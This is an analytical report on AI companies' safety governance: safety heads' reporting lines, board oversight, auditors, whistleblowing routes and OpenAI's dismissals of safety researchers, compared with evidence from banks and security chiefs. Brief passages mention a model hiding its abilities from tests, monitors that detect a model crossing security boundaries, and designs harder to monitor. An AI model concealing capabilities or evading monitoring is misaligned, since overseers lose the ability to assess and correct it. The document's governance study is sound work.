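These rules, set out in a framework from April 2025, are also changing. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but on August 18 the company announced plans to revise it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as already under way. The five steps may therefore have been replaced, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, is a good place to start checking before relying on them.

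The August announcement also describes a case that should have tested the whole chain. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt, in which some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused.

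That satisfied the framework only if the new security measures met the Critical standard, and someone had to decide whether they did. The announcement mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the SSC. The SSC may have demanded the slowdown, approved it, or learned of it from the executives afterwards. If OpenAI published the date the SSC first discussed Astra, outsiders would learn more about the committee's role than from any description of its powers.

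### What Anthropic's directors and trustees approve

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The one exception is for decisions that rest largely on a comparison with competitors.

Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve a report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, executives might argue that releasing a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon adds little danger because a competitor's model already gives the same help. If the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, the report must also cover how competitors' models and safeguards compare, how much the comparison mattered, what benefits Anthropic expects, and what it did to alert the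 public and encourage regulation.

The exception is well chosen, because almost any company can point to a worse competitor. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role. If the chief executive and the RSO decide, they can keep the board out of the approval by calling the comparison minor. The directors could object when they read the report, but the decision would already have been made.

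Each report to Anthropic's directors comes with the employees' feedback, so the directors get more than a summary. They also get a quarterly update on reports of possible policy violations, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic must tell them promptly about a confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one director must receive it.

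The trustees can request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment, so the directors may have to vote before they see the criticism. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and trustees consider a report, and may require this later.

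The directors see only two to four risk reports a year. If Anthropic starts using a new model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. A director might read that discussion months after employees began using the model. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

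The policy doesn't give the RSO a right to meet the directors without the chief executive, and the two send the reports together. By custom, the RSO may still be able to speak to the directors privately, especially if the RSO is a founder, but a successor couldn't count on that.

Who elects the directors also affects how they would treat such an appeal. The LTBT can elect a majority of them, and under the October 2026 prospectus the founders' company will have no vote on those seats. Its 50.1% of the general stockholder votes would probably let it decide who fills any seats elected by ordinary stockholders. A safety head who disagreed with the founders would therefore have reason to seek support from the directors elected by the LTBT. She might be reluctant to go first to the chair, Daniela Amodei, who is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

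### Schuett's case for internal auditors

Schuett proposes that the head of internal audit at an AI company report to the board, usually through its audit committee. He starts with outside directors, who are responsible for overseeing risks that other people know far more about. They work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear.

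Schuett proposes giving the board two separate sources. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells them how far to trust that account. At Tarnbrook, for example, the executives might tell the directors that the new model had passed its tests for biological weapons. An auditor could add that the team that trained the model also ran the tests and dropped the hardest one in March.

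Schuett gives several reasons why a company's tests might mislead its board. Nobody may have tested for a particular danger, or laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. People who want to release a model may play down a worrying result, perhaps without noticing. Most tests also measure what a model does without explaining why, which would be a serious problem if the model were hiding its abilities. Auditors could look into all of these problems. They could also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety policy in substance or only in form.

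Schuett uses OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a warning. The directors dismissed Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information and even lied to them. Some of them then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. Schuett adds that many details were not public and that auditors might not have changed the outcome.

One of three limits Schuett sees in his proposal is that auditors take up senior people's time and may find flaws that delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an audit could have added weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company too, and points out that Google's parent lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But if a company releases a model every eight weeks, a two-month audit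 takes up the whole cycle, so auditors would have to spend most of their time on the testing process and leave individual models to others.

Executives can also gain informal influence over auditors who are formally independent, so Schuett wants outside auditors as well. He also worries that the benefits depend on the individual auditors, and that few candidates know both auditing and advanced AI. He suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

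An internal auditor can't replace a safety head's second reporting line to the board. Auditors mostly check whether a process works, and they might not get to the hospital finding until the following quarter. If Tarnbrook made the Vice President its auditor too, to save money, she would be checking tests that her own team had designed.

### Commitment 8 of the European code

Commitment 8 in the Safety and Security chapter of the European code covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Besides separating the executives who own these risks from the executive who monitors them, it requires companies that sign to make clear who is responsible for oversight and assurance. A board committee or another suitable independent body can oversee how the company assesses and reduces the risks. Assurance means checking whether that work is adequate and telling the overseers.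 A head of internal audit could do this, and outside auditors can contribute.

Commitment 8 comes close to Schuett's model of a board with its own source of information, but it doesn't require the safety head to report to the board, or even to the chief executive. A company could meet the commitment with a safety head three layers down, as long as a more senior executive did the monitoring.

The code leaves companies much room in how they assign oversight, as OpenAI's arrangement shows. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarizes how the company meets the code. For European purposes, the directors of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk. Both they and the SSC receive material changes to the framework. The framework doesn't name the Irish directors. If they are employees of the group, they may be overseeing decisions made by their own superiors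 in San Francisco. The framework also doesn't identify the executives who own and monitor the risks, and it refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for more on how OpenAI decides on releases.

The two OpenAI documents define the gravest risks differently. The summary for regulators covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger that might kill 200 people falls within the Irish board's duties but below the framework's threshold. The SSC could still take it up, since Kolter says its concerns cover the whole range of safety and security issues, including users' mental health.

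Commitment 8 is in the safety chapter, so it applies to xAI as well as to the companies that signed the whole code. The code is voluntary, so regulators can't fine a company just for lacking a board committee. But they can enforce the AI Act, the law behind the code, which requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act, and companies that don't sign have to show it by other means. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission's power to fine these companies began on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

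California may have more power to enforce what OpenAI has written about its own boards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the safety policy that OpenAI must publish under the state's SB-53, which allows fines when a company breaks its own policy. If OpenAI made a material change without showing it to the SSC, the state could argue that the company had broken its policy.

### Whether part-time directors can keep up

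The main objection to relying on a board is that directors meet rarely and know only what executives show them. A board that meets four times a year has about 91 days between meetings. If a safety team finds a serious flaw nine days before a release, and meetings aren't timed to releases, the chance that the board meets before the release is about 10%.

Urgent meetings can solve part of this, if the safety head can call them herself and enough directors can join at short notice. Some decisions must be made too quickly for any meeting. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety, security and research teams when a model appears to cross a critical security boundary. If the teams can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Directors can approve such a rule in advance and ask every quarter how often someone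 overrode it.

Private sessions deal with the information problem. Heads of internal audit get a private meeting with the board once a year. That would be too infrequent for a safety head, since a company with an eight-week release cycle releases six or seven models in that time. A short private session at every board meeting would be better, partly because a fixed appointment doesn't look like an accusation. If the Vice President has to ask for a meeting, the research chief will know something is wrong before she speaks.

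She may still keep quiet in the session if the research chief can fire her the next morning. Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal removes that threat but leaves milder ones. Nobody dismissed Tarnbrook's Vice President when she moved under the research chief in April, so a rule that covered only dismissal wouldn't have applied. To protect her, it would also have to cover a change of manager, a cut in pay and the removal of a large part of her team. Such a rule also makes a poor safety head harder to replace, so the directors would need to decide quickly when an executive has good grounds.

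The board's power of consent does little if the directors won't use it. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but he was back within days. Directors who remember this may hesitate to back a safety head against a popular chief executive. AI companies have published too little to show how often such conflicts arise, so bank boards, which have supervised risk officers for longer, are a better source of evidence.

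Even a frank safety head can give directors only her own view, so they also need a way to check it, such as auditors, outside reviewers, or a few staff who work for the committee and can ask for raw test results. Without staff, a committee of four part-time members must rely on the company's employees for every follow-up question. One technical expert on the committee helps, but the others may defer to him, and then the board's judgment depends on how much time he has that week.

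Someone inside a company can check how well its board oversees safety by looking at the last five releases. The useful records are the date the directors received the full test results, any test they asked for that the executives hadn't offered, and any change they made to the release. Kolter's committee could publish part of this, such as the number of releases it delayed each year, without naming models or breaking confidentiality.

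## Evidence on reporting lines from other industries

Banks appointed risk officers long before AI companies appointed safety heads. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) reports that 40% of the large American banking groups in its sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008. This executive is responsible for risk across the whole bank. These officers' reporting lines differed between banks when the financial crisis began in 2007, so researchers can compare how the banks fared. Corporate security chiefs and hospital compliance officers offer further comparisons, but the data are weaker.

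### Risk officers who report to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 85 large US banks. They searched the banks' filings to find whom the risk officer reported to in 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and measured each bank's share return from July 2007 to December 2008. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 banks had neither arrangement.

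The average bank's shares lost 26%. The table gives the study's estimates in percentage points, compared with the 72 other banks and adjusted for differences in size, capital, deposits, loans, sources of income, earlier returns, large shareholders and the make-up of the board.

| Outcome | Officer reports to the board | Officer reports to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Share return, 85 banks | +24.1 | −27.8 |
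| Share return, also adjusted for losses in the 1998 crisis, 75 banks | +29.4 | −31.5 |
| Profit in 2007 and 2008 as a share of 2006 equity, 85 banks | +9.5 | −16.6 |

The first row implies that a bank whose shares would otherwise have lost 26% would have lost about 2% if its risk officer reported to the board, and about 54% if the officer reported to the chief executive. It is hard to believe that the reporting line alone caused such a large difference. The groups are also very small. If one bank in a group of six lost everything instead of the usual 26%, the group's average return would fall by about 12 points.

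Aebi and colleagues attribute the result to a conflict of interest. The chief executive wants growth, the risk officer wants to limit the risks taken to get it, and a risk officer who reports to the chief executive tends to lose when they disagree. They recommend putting the two executives on the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board.

Before the crisis, though, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief, according to the paper. If many of the 72 other banks were like that, then banks with a risk officer directly under the chief executive did worse than banks where the job was more junior. A conflict with the chief executive can't easily explain this, since the finance chief works for the chief executive too. Perhaps some banks appointed a prominent risk officer because they were already taking large risks.

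In some of the study's comparisons, banks with more independent directors had lower returns. The authors suspect that these boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A risk officer who reports to such a board may get no more support from it than from the chief executive.

### The risk officer's rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli followed 72 banking groups from 1995 to 2010 and built an index of how strong each group's risk management was. It combines six facts:

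- whether the group has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether they are among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether an independent member of the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average

The index does not include the risk officer's own reporting line. A second version adds whether the managers' main risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive. The results were similar, but because that version combines seven facts, they can't show what the committee's reporting line contributed.

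The main outcome is "tail risk", a bank's average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. It averaged 4.7% a day across the whole period. When a group's index rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large improvement, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, which would cut a typical loss from 4.7% to 4.1%. Comparisons between different groups showed a smaller reduction of about 5%. The estimates adjust for size, profits, capital, bad loans and many other factors. In the crisis years, tail risk was about 11% lower for groups whose index had been one standard deviation higher before the crisis.

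These effects are smaller than those Aebi and colleagues found, and easier to believe. But they may come more from the board than from the risk officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with a better risk committee, and higher profits with a better-paid risk officer. When they compared each banking group only with itself over the full period, neither the committee nor the officer's pay alone had a clear effect on tail risk.

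The two studies differ on whether strong risk management hurts performance in normal years. Aebi and colleagues warn that their preferred arrangement may reduce returns in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli found that groups with a higher index made higher profits even then, although their shares did no better. A later study of US banking groups, *Risk governance*, links better performance to boards that adopt formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. Of the three studies, only the one by Aebi and colleagues measured the risk officer's reporting line, and its result depends on 13 banks.

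### Security chiefs under the technology chief

A company's chief information security officer (CISO) protects its computers and data. IANS Research's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) found that most CISOs report into a technical department, often to the chief information officer, who runs the company's computer systems. AI safety heads who report to a research chief are in a similar position.

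The closest scholarly comparison is Gao's 2023 dissertation, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, which followed companies over several years. Companies that gave more attention to security tended to have lower operating income, but the link was weaker when the security chief reported to someone outside the IT department. This suggests that reporting outside IT makes security less costly to the business, but it doesn't show that these companies had fewer break-ins, the outcome most relevant to safety.

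Gao also studied chief digital officers, who introduce new technology, and found the opposite. Companies that invested in digital transformation had higher market valuations, but this link was weaker when the chief digital officer reported outside IT. So executives who protect systems seem to do better reporting outside the technical department and those who build new ones inside it, but a safety head often does both jobs.

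*The influence of a good relationship* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) found that security chiefs who reported independently of IT had better relations with internal auditors. Companies where those relations were good reported more weaknesses in their controls and detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents did serious harm. The researchers count this as a success because they believe other companies missed such incidents. Someone who only counted incidents would conclude that the independent security chiefs were doing worse.

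Figures on losses come from industry surveys, which are less reliable. A 2014 article reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list uses a survey of more than 9,000 people. In that survey, companies whose security chief reported to the chief information officer had 46% higher financial losses from security incidents and 14% more downtime than those whose security chief reported to the chief executive. The article was a reply to the security analyst John Pescatore, who had argued that having the security chief report to the chief information officer neither improves nor weakens security.

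In *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs*, the consultancy Forrester found that 19% of security chiefs who report to the chief executive or board estimated that their company had suffered three to five breaches, against 29% of those who report to IT. Forrester concludes that companies should promote their security chiefs. But the breach counts are the respondents' own estimates, and the comparison could look different among companies with one breach or with ten.

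In *From Oversight to Resilience*, Varghese and Bui (2026) are using the cybersecurity section of American companies' annual reports to find out who security chiefs report to, and will compare these reporting lines with what happened after breaches. They describe the existing evidence as limited. Their study may soon improve on it, but they have not reported results yet.

### Compliance officers in hospitals

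A hospital's compliance officer checks that the hospital follows the law, especially when it bills the government for treatment. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, who investigates fraud in these payments, advises in the *General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) that this officer report either to the board or to the chief executive. If the officer reports to the chief executive, the inspector general advises that the officer also have direct and independent access to the board. The guidance advises against having compliance officers lead the legal or finance departments, or report to them.

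The inspector general wrote in 1998 guidance for hospitals that a separate compliance officer helps keep legal reviews and financial analyses objective, and acts as a check on the executives who run the legal and finance departments. The guidance made an allowance for hospitals too small to separate the jobs.

Suppose a compliance officer discovers that a hospital has charged the government for longer appointments than patients received. The finance chief has already counted the money as income. The general counsel may have to defend the hospital if the government sues, and may prefer to say as little as possible. Either could have good reasons to want a narrower investigation, and could order one if the officer reported to them.

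The inspector general's advice draws on experience with many fraud cases, not on a comparison of how hospitals with different reporting lines performed. It also seems to conflict with the bank study, in which banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive had the worst results. The access to the board that the inspector general asks for may explain the difference. Aebi and colleagues recorded whom the risk officers reported to, but not whether those under the chief executive could also go to the directors on their own.

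If Microsoft followed the hospital guidance, Natasha Crampton could not report to its chief legal officer. Reporting to Brad Smith would be borderline, because he is the company's president but also oversees its legal division. The argument applies most to the part of her office's work that resembles compliance, such as checking whether engineers followed the rules, and less to deciding what the rules for a new kind of model should be.

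### Do careful companies choose careful reporting lines?

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that a careful company may give its risk officer a strong reporting line and also avoid large risks for other reasons. The reporting line would then reflect the company's caution without causing it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, half are cautious and half are aggressive. In a crisis the cautious banks lose 20% and the aggressive ones 40%, regardless of whom their risk officers report to. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the aggressive ones have risk officers who report to the board. Those 50 banks lose 24% on average, while the other 50 lose 36%. An outsider would see a 12-point advantage for reporting to the board, although the reporting line made no difference to any bank's losses.

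Aebi and colleagues deal with part of this problem. They used reporting lines from 2006, so losses in the crisis can't have caused them. They also adjusted for each bank's losses in the 1998 crisis, which may reflect a lasting willingness to take risks, and the estimates didn't shrink. But two banks with the same losses in 1998 could still have had very different attitudes to risk by 2006. To address this, they would have needed an "instrument", something that changes a bank's reporting line but affects its losses in no other way. They write that no valid one exists.

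Ellul and Yerramilli did more to rule out other explanations for the link between stronger risk management and lower tail risk. They compared each banking group with itself in other years, which removes the effect of cultural differences that don't change over time. They controlled for the group's earlier tail risk, in case a bad year had led it both to take fewer risks and to strengthen its controls. As an instrument, they used how much other groups of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, since a bank may copy its peers even if it hasn't become more cautious itself. The link held in all three tests.

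The instrument is open to doubt because banks of similar size often have similar businesses and face similar rules, so something that led the peers to strengthen their controls might also have made the bank safer in some other way. The authors also found signs that culture matters. Groups with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not improve it more than other groups. They conclude that both explanations are probably partly true and very hard to separate.

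The security studies do less to separate the effect of the reporting line from that of a company's commitment to security. Gao followed companies over time and allowed for trends in each industry, but a company could have moved its security chief because it had become more serious about security. The industry surveys only compare groups of companies. IANS Research observes that security chiefs join the top leadership under the chief executive mainly at companies that consider security critical to their success. Those companies probably also spend more on security.

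A simple comparison of companies can also make a stronger reporting line look less useful than it is. *The role of the chief information security officer* (Karanja, 2017) found that some companies reorganized their security and hired a security chief after a breach. *The Chief Information Security Officer* (Karanja et al., 2017) found that security chiefs in newly created posts tended to report to the chief executive, while replacements tended to report to the chief information officer. If breaches lead companies to create these posts, companies whose security chief reports to the chief executive will have worse breach histories.

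Researchers could learn more from a company that changed the reporting line for reasons unrelated to caution. OpenAI's transfer of its safety team in March 2026 is close to such a case, because the stated reason was the demands on Sam Altman's time. Researchers with access to internal records could compare how often safety objections changed a launch before and after that month. The comparison would be rough, because OpenAI's models, release schedule and safety managers also kept changing.

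### What carries over to AI companies

Bank losses are easy to measure, since share prices change every trading day. Ellul and Yerramilli had nearly 1,000 annual observations. Seven AI companies observed for five years would give 35, and most of those years might contain no serious safety failure that outsiders know about. A company with a poor reporting line could avoid such a failure for years by luck. Researchers would have to use more frequent events, such as dangerous flaws found before a release. As in the security studies, those counts would be hard to interpret, because a company that finds 20 flaws may have a worse model than one that finds five, or a better safety team.

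Share prices also measure harm to shareholders. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would own no shares in the company, so a reporting line that protects investors might not protect the public. A safety head who reports to the board therefore depends on what the directors think they are responsible for protecting. OpenAI has promised to put safety ahead of financial considerations, and trustees have a role in electing Anthropic's directors. These arrangements could make both boards more receptive to a safety warning than bank boards were in 2006, but the bank studies can't confirm that.

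A bank's risk officer mainly sets limits on other people's work and checks that they keep to them. Safety staff at an AI company also invent safeguards, often by changing how a model is trained. The bank evidence therefore applies best to the staff who evaluate models and advise on releases. The chief digital officers in Gao's study may be a closer comparison for staff who develop new training methods, and those officers seemed to do better inside the technical department. This gives some support to putting safety researchers and evaluators under different managers, but no study here tested such a split.

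The third difference is that bank supervisors can ask whom a risk officer reports to, check whether the arrangement works in practice and press the bank to change it. That pressure doesn't always produce a powerful risk officer. But Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that banks, at least large ones under regular inspection, generally didn't appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors while leaving the real power with traders and executives.

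No supervisor inspects the safety head's reporting line at an AI company in this way, and the European code lets the company choose who manages the safety head. An AI company could announce that its safety head reports to the board, then have the board meet her briefly twice a year and let the research chief control her budget. Researchers who relied on announcements would count that as a strong reporting line, and might conclude that strong lines don't work.

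## How a safety concern gets past the safety head's own manager

Suppose an evaluator at Tarnbrook notices that the new model passed its biological weapons test only after someone had removed the hardest questions. She tells her team lead, the team lead tells the Vice President of Safety, and the Vice President tells the research chief, who should tell the chief executive. Any of these three managers can decide not to pass the concern on, and the research chief has the most reason to, because his own staff removed the questions.

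Most concerns should still go through the safety head's manager. Managers know the background and can fix many problems in an afternoon, and directors who received every odd test result would soon stop reading them. A second route is for the few concerns that a manager misjudges or would rather not pass on.

### The chance that a warning arrives

If a concern must go through three managers to reach the chief executive, and each independently passes it on with a probability of 0.8, it gets there with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. About half the concerns are lost, even though none of the managers is especially timid or dishonest.

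Suppose Tarnbrook adds a hotline to an outside director, who has a 0.8 probability of getting the concern to the chief executive, whatever the managers do. The probability that both routes fail is 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.10, so the concern reaches the chief executive with a probability of about 0.90.

The gain is smaller if both routes depend on the same executive. Suppose the hotline goes to a compliance officer without technical training, who forwards every report to the research chief for his opinion. Every report now goes through the research chief, who still stops one in five, so the probability that a concern gets past him drops to 0.80.

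The difference is much larger for concerns about the research chief's own work. The second row of the table shows the result if he passes on only one in five of those concerns.

| Concern | Managers only | With a hotline to a director | With a hotline that ends with the research chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| About the research chief's own work | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

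If Tarnbrook tried out the shared hotline with ordinary concerns, it would probably be satisfied with the results, but the evaluator with the missing test questions would still have little chance of being heard.

These invented figures also assume that employees always try both routes. If fear keeps half of them from using the hotline to the director, the average probability that an ordinary concern gets through is 0.71. Whoever receives the concern may also not act on it.

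### Who may use the route, and for what

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB-53 has required companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to give certain employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's rules for AI developers.

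Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have this right. The evaluator at Tarnbrook would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the test servers and happens to see the questions disappear might not.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from July 2026, lets "Anthropic staff" report suspected breaches of that policy. A separate noncompliance policy, updated in February 2026, contains the procedure. AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers in AI, reviewed the noncompliance policy and thinks it also covers research partners and organizations that test Anthropic's models. So the two documents seem to differ on who may report, which could matter for contractors. Anthropic ran contractors' exchanges without filters against biological weapons for eleven months. Those contractors may have been well placed to notice, but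 it isn't clear that they counted as staff.

AIWI also points out that the noncompliance policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy, so it is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published at the time of the review.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* treats AI safety concerns as separate from misconduct. According to AIWI, the examples include violations of the Preparedness Framework, unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The last example would probably cover Tarnbrook's missing questions even if nobody had broken a rule.

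OpenAI encourages employees to use "normal, good-faith dialogue whenever possible" before they make a formal report. Talking is faster and less frightening, but it may leave no record. Anthropic's duties to investigate, document the findings and update the board begin when it receives a report. An employee who mentions a problem over lunch may get it fixed the same day, but the board might never hear of it. A company can reduce this risk by letting employees ask at any point for a conversation to be treated as a formal report.

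### Who receives the concern

Under Anthropic's noncompliance policy, reports go to the RSO by default, and employees can send them anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting system. The RSO is a sensible choice for honest mistakes because he knows the rules and can have the problem corrected. But he also approves models and oversees how the company carries out the policy, so many reports will concern something he approved or should have noticed.

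Version 3.4 of the scaling policy requires that staff be able to take a concern to more than one person, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. That executive could still be the RSO's own manager or a close colleague. If the RSO is a founder, the executive could be another founder.

The two documents are compatible if the RSO is the default and employees can choose someone else. They could also have become inconsistent, since Anthropic put four more versions of the scaling policy into effect between April and July, and AIWI may have reviewed the noncompliance policy before its February update. A frightened employee shouldn't have to work out which text is current, so the reporting form should list the recipients by name.

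Anthropic requires that a director receive any report about the conduct of its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but it doesn't bar the RSO from also receiving the report or require the director to be independent of the executives. Daniela Amodei would qualify because she is a director, but as president she is also the RSO's colleague and possibly his manager. A director who holds no other post in the company would be a better choice.

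OpenAI introduced an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024 for employees who don't want to go to their manager or to the human resources, compliance or legal teams. When someone reports a possible violation of the law or company policy, the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle it, and they may share some cases with the board's Audit Committee.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently, sending them to subject experts and senior leaders and possibly to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found it unclear whether the experts come from inside the company. If they do, the people best able to judge a concern about training may work for the research chief, so this route would depend on him too. AIWI welcomes the compliance team's central role because it had worried that OpenAI's lawyers had conflicts of interest.

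### Deadlines and the board

SB-53 requires the company to give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

These deadlines are too long for a dispute about a release. In July, Tarnbrook's safety team found the hospital problem nine days before launch. A first update after 30 days would have come three weeks after the model went on sale.

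Anthropic promises to investigate reports and to notify the board of serious confirmed breaches "promptly", but it sets no deadline. Because a breach must be confirmed first, a slow investigation can delay the notice without breaking the rule. OpenAI has introduced timelines for its process, which AIWI counts as an improvement.

A company could set the deadline for answering a concern by how soon the affected decision will be made. Tarnbrook might require an answer within two working days whenever a release is less than a month away, and automatically send the concern to the next recipient if nobody answers. Without automatic forwarding, a recipient can stop a concern by ignoring it, unless the employee finds the courage to raise it again.

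Quarterly updates are more useful for finding patterns. Anthropic includes unsubstantiated reports in its updates, and a director could learn more from five such reports about the same test than from one confirmed breach of a minor rule. But the director would need to know what each report was about, and the scaling policy doesn't specify how detailed the updates must be.

Anthropic has two other checks that don't depend on the RSO forwarding a report. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted risk reports, so staff who know of a problem can see whether the company has left it out. About once a year, an outside reviewer also assesses whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could check how the company handled reports from staff, but the review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

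### Protecting the person who speaks up

Anonymity protects people less than it seems to. If only four people saw a test result, the research chief can probably guess who reported it, so the company also needs rules about what managers may do to someone they suspect of reporting.

SB-53 forbids retaliation against covered employees who take a qualifying concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections don't cover disclosures to a newspaper.

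Anthropic's policy goes further on public criticism. In it, the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It also promises protection from retaliation for people who report breaches, but the policy doesn't specify who would review a dismissal that the RSO or the chief executive had approved.

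### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives the reason as alleged mishandling of sensitive information. About a week later, the three wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies oversee safety at OpenAI.

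In the letter, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information to the press for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They then give a separate account of each person's conduct:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was still working out its rules for such an investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
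- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He discussed this with directors and top executives, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and "checked in with his reporting line" throughout.

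This is the researchers' account, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish. Neither side says the dismissals were punishment for a formal safety report, so rules against retaliation may not apply.

Balesni's case is the most relevant to reporting lines because, by his account, both his managers and people well above them knew about his work. The letter doesn't record what his managers told him. A manager may agree in a meeting without understanding exactly what an employee plans to share, and another executive may later take a stricter view. Written approval that named the documents and the people who could receive them would have protected Balesni better and given OpenAI a clear rule to enforce. The three researchers make a similar request for clear instructions on how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

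They also write that the dismissals and the rumors around them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, fewer employees may raise concerns through any route, even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals. A company could tell its staff which rules the dismissed employees broke, as far as privacy allows. It could also ask a director to review the evidence before dismissing anyone who works on safety, although this would delay its response to a suspected serious leak.

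It isn't clear whether the SSC answered the letter. OpenAI says the SSC can delay a release, but that authority doesn't obviously allow it to reverse a dismissal.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his job as leading transparency work on the safety team, so he wasn't necessarily a "safety leader" as the first headline implies. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

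Robinson argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He thinks this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. He also thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants.

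OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That doesn't answer his main objection, because improving safeguards after each problem is the method he criticizes.

A hotline wouldn't have been much use to Robinson. He blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and an investigator could hardly confirm or reject a complaint that the whole company moves too fast. Only the top executives or the board could act on it. A safety head who regularly meets the directors without other executives present could make such an argument to them, with evidence from several launches. It would help to know whether Robinson or his managers took the argument to the SSC, and what the committee did with it.

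### Disputes with outside assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company as assessors. They don't report to anyone at OpenAI, so a research chief can't cut their pay or block their promotion. But they depend on OpenAI for access to models, records and people, and the agreements need a way to settle disputes over that access.

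Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the steps:

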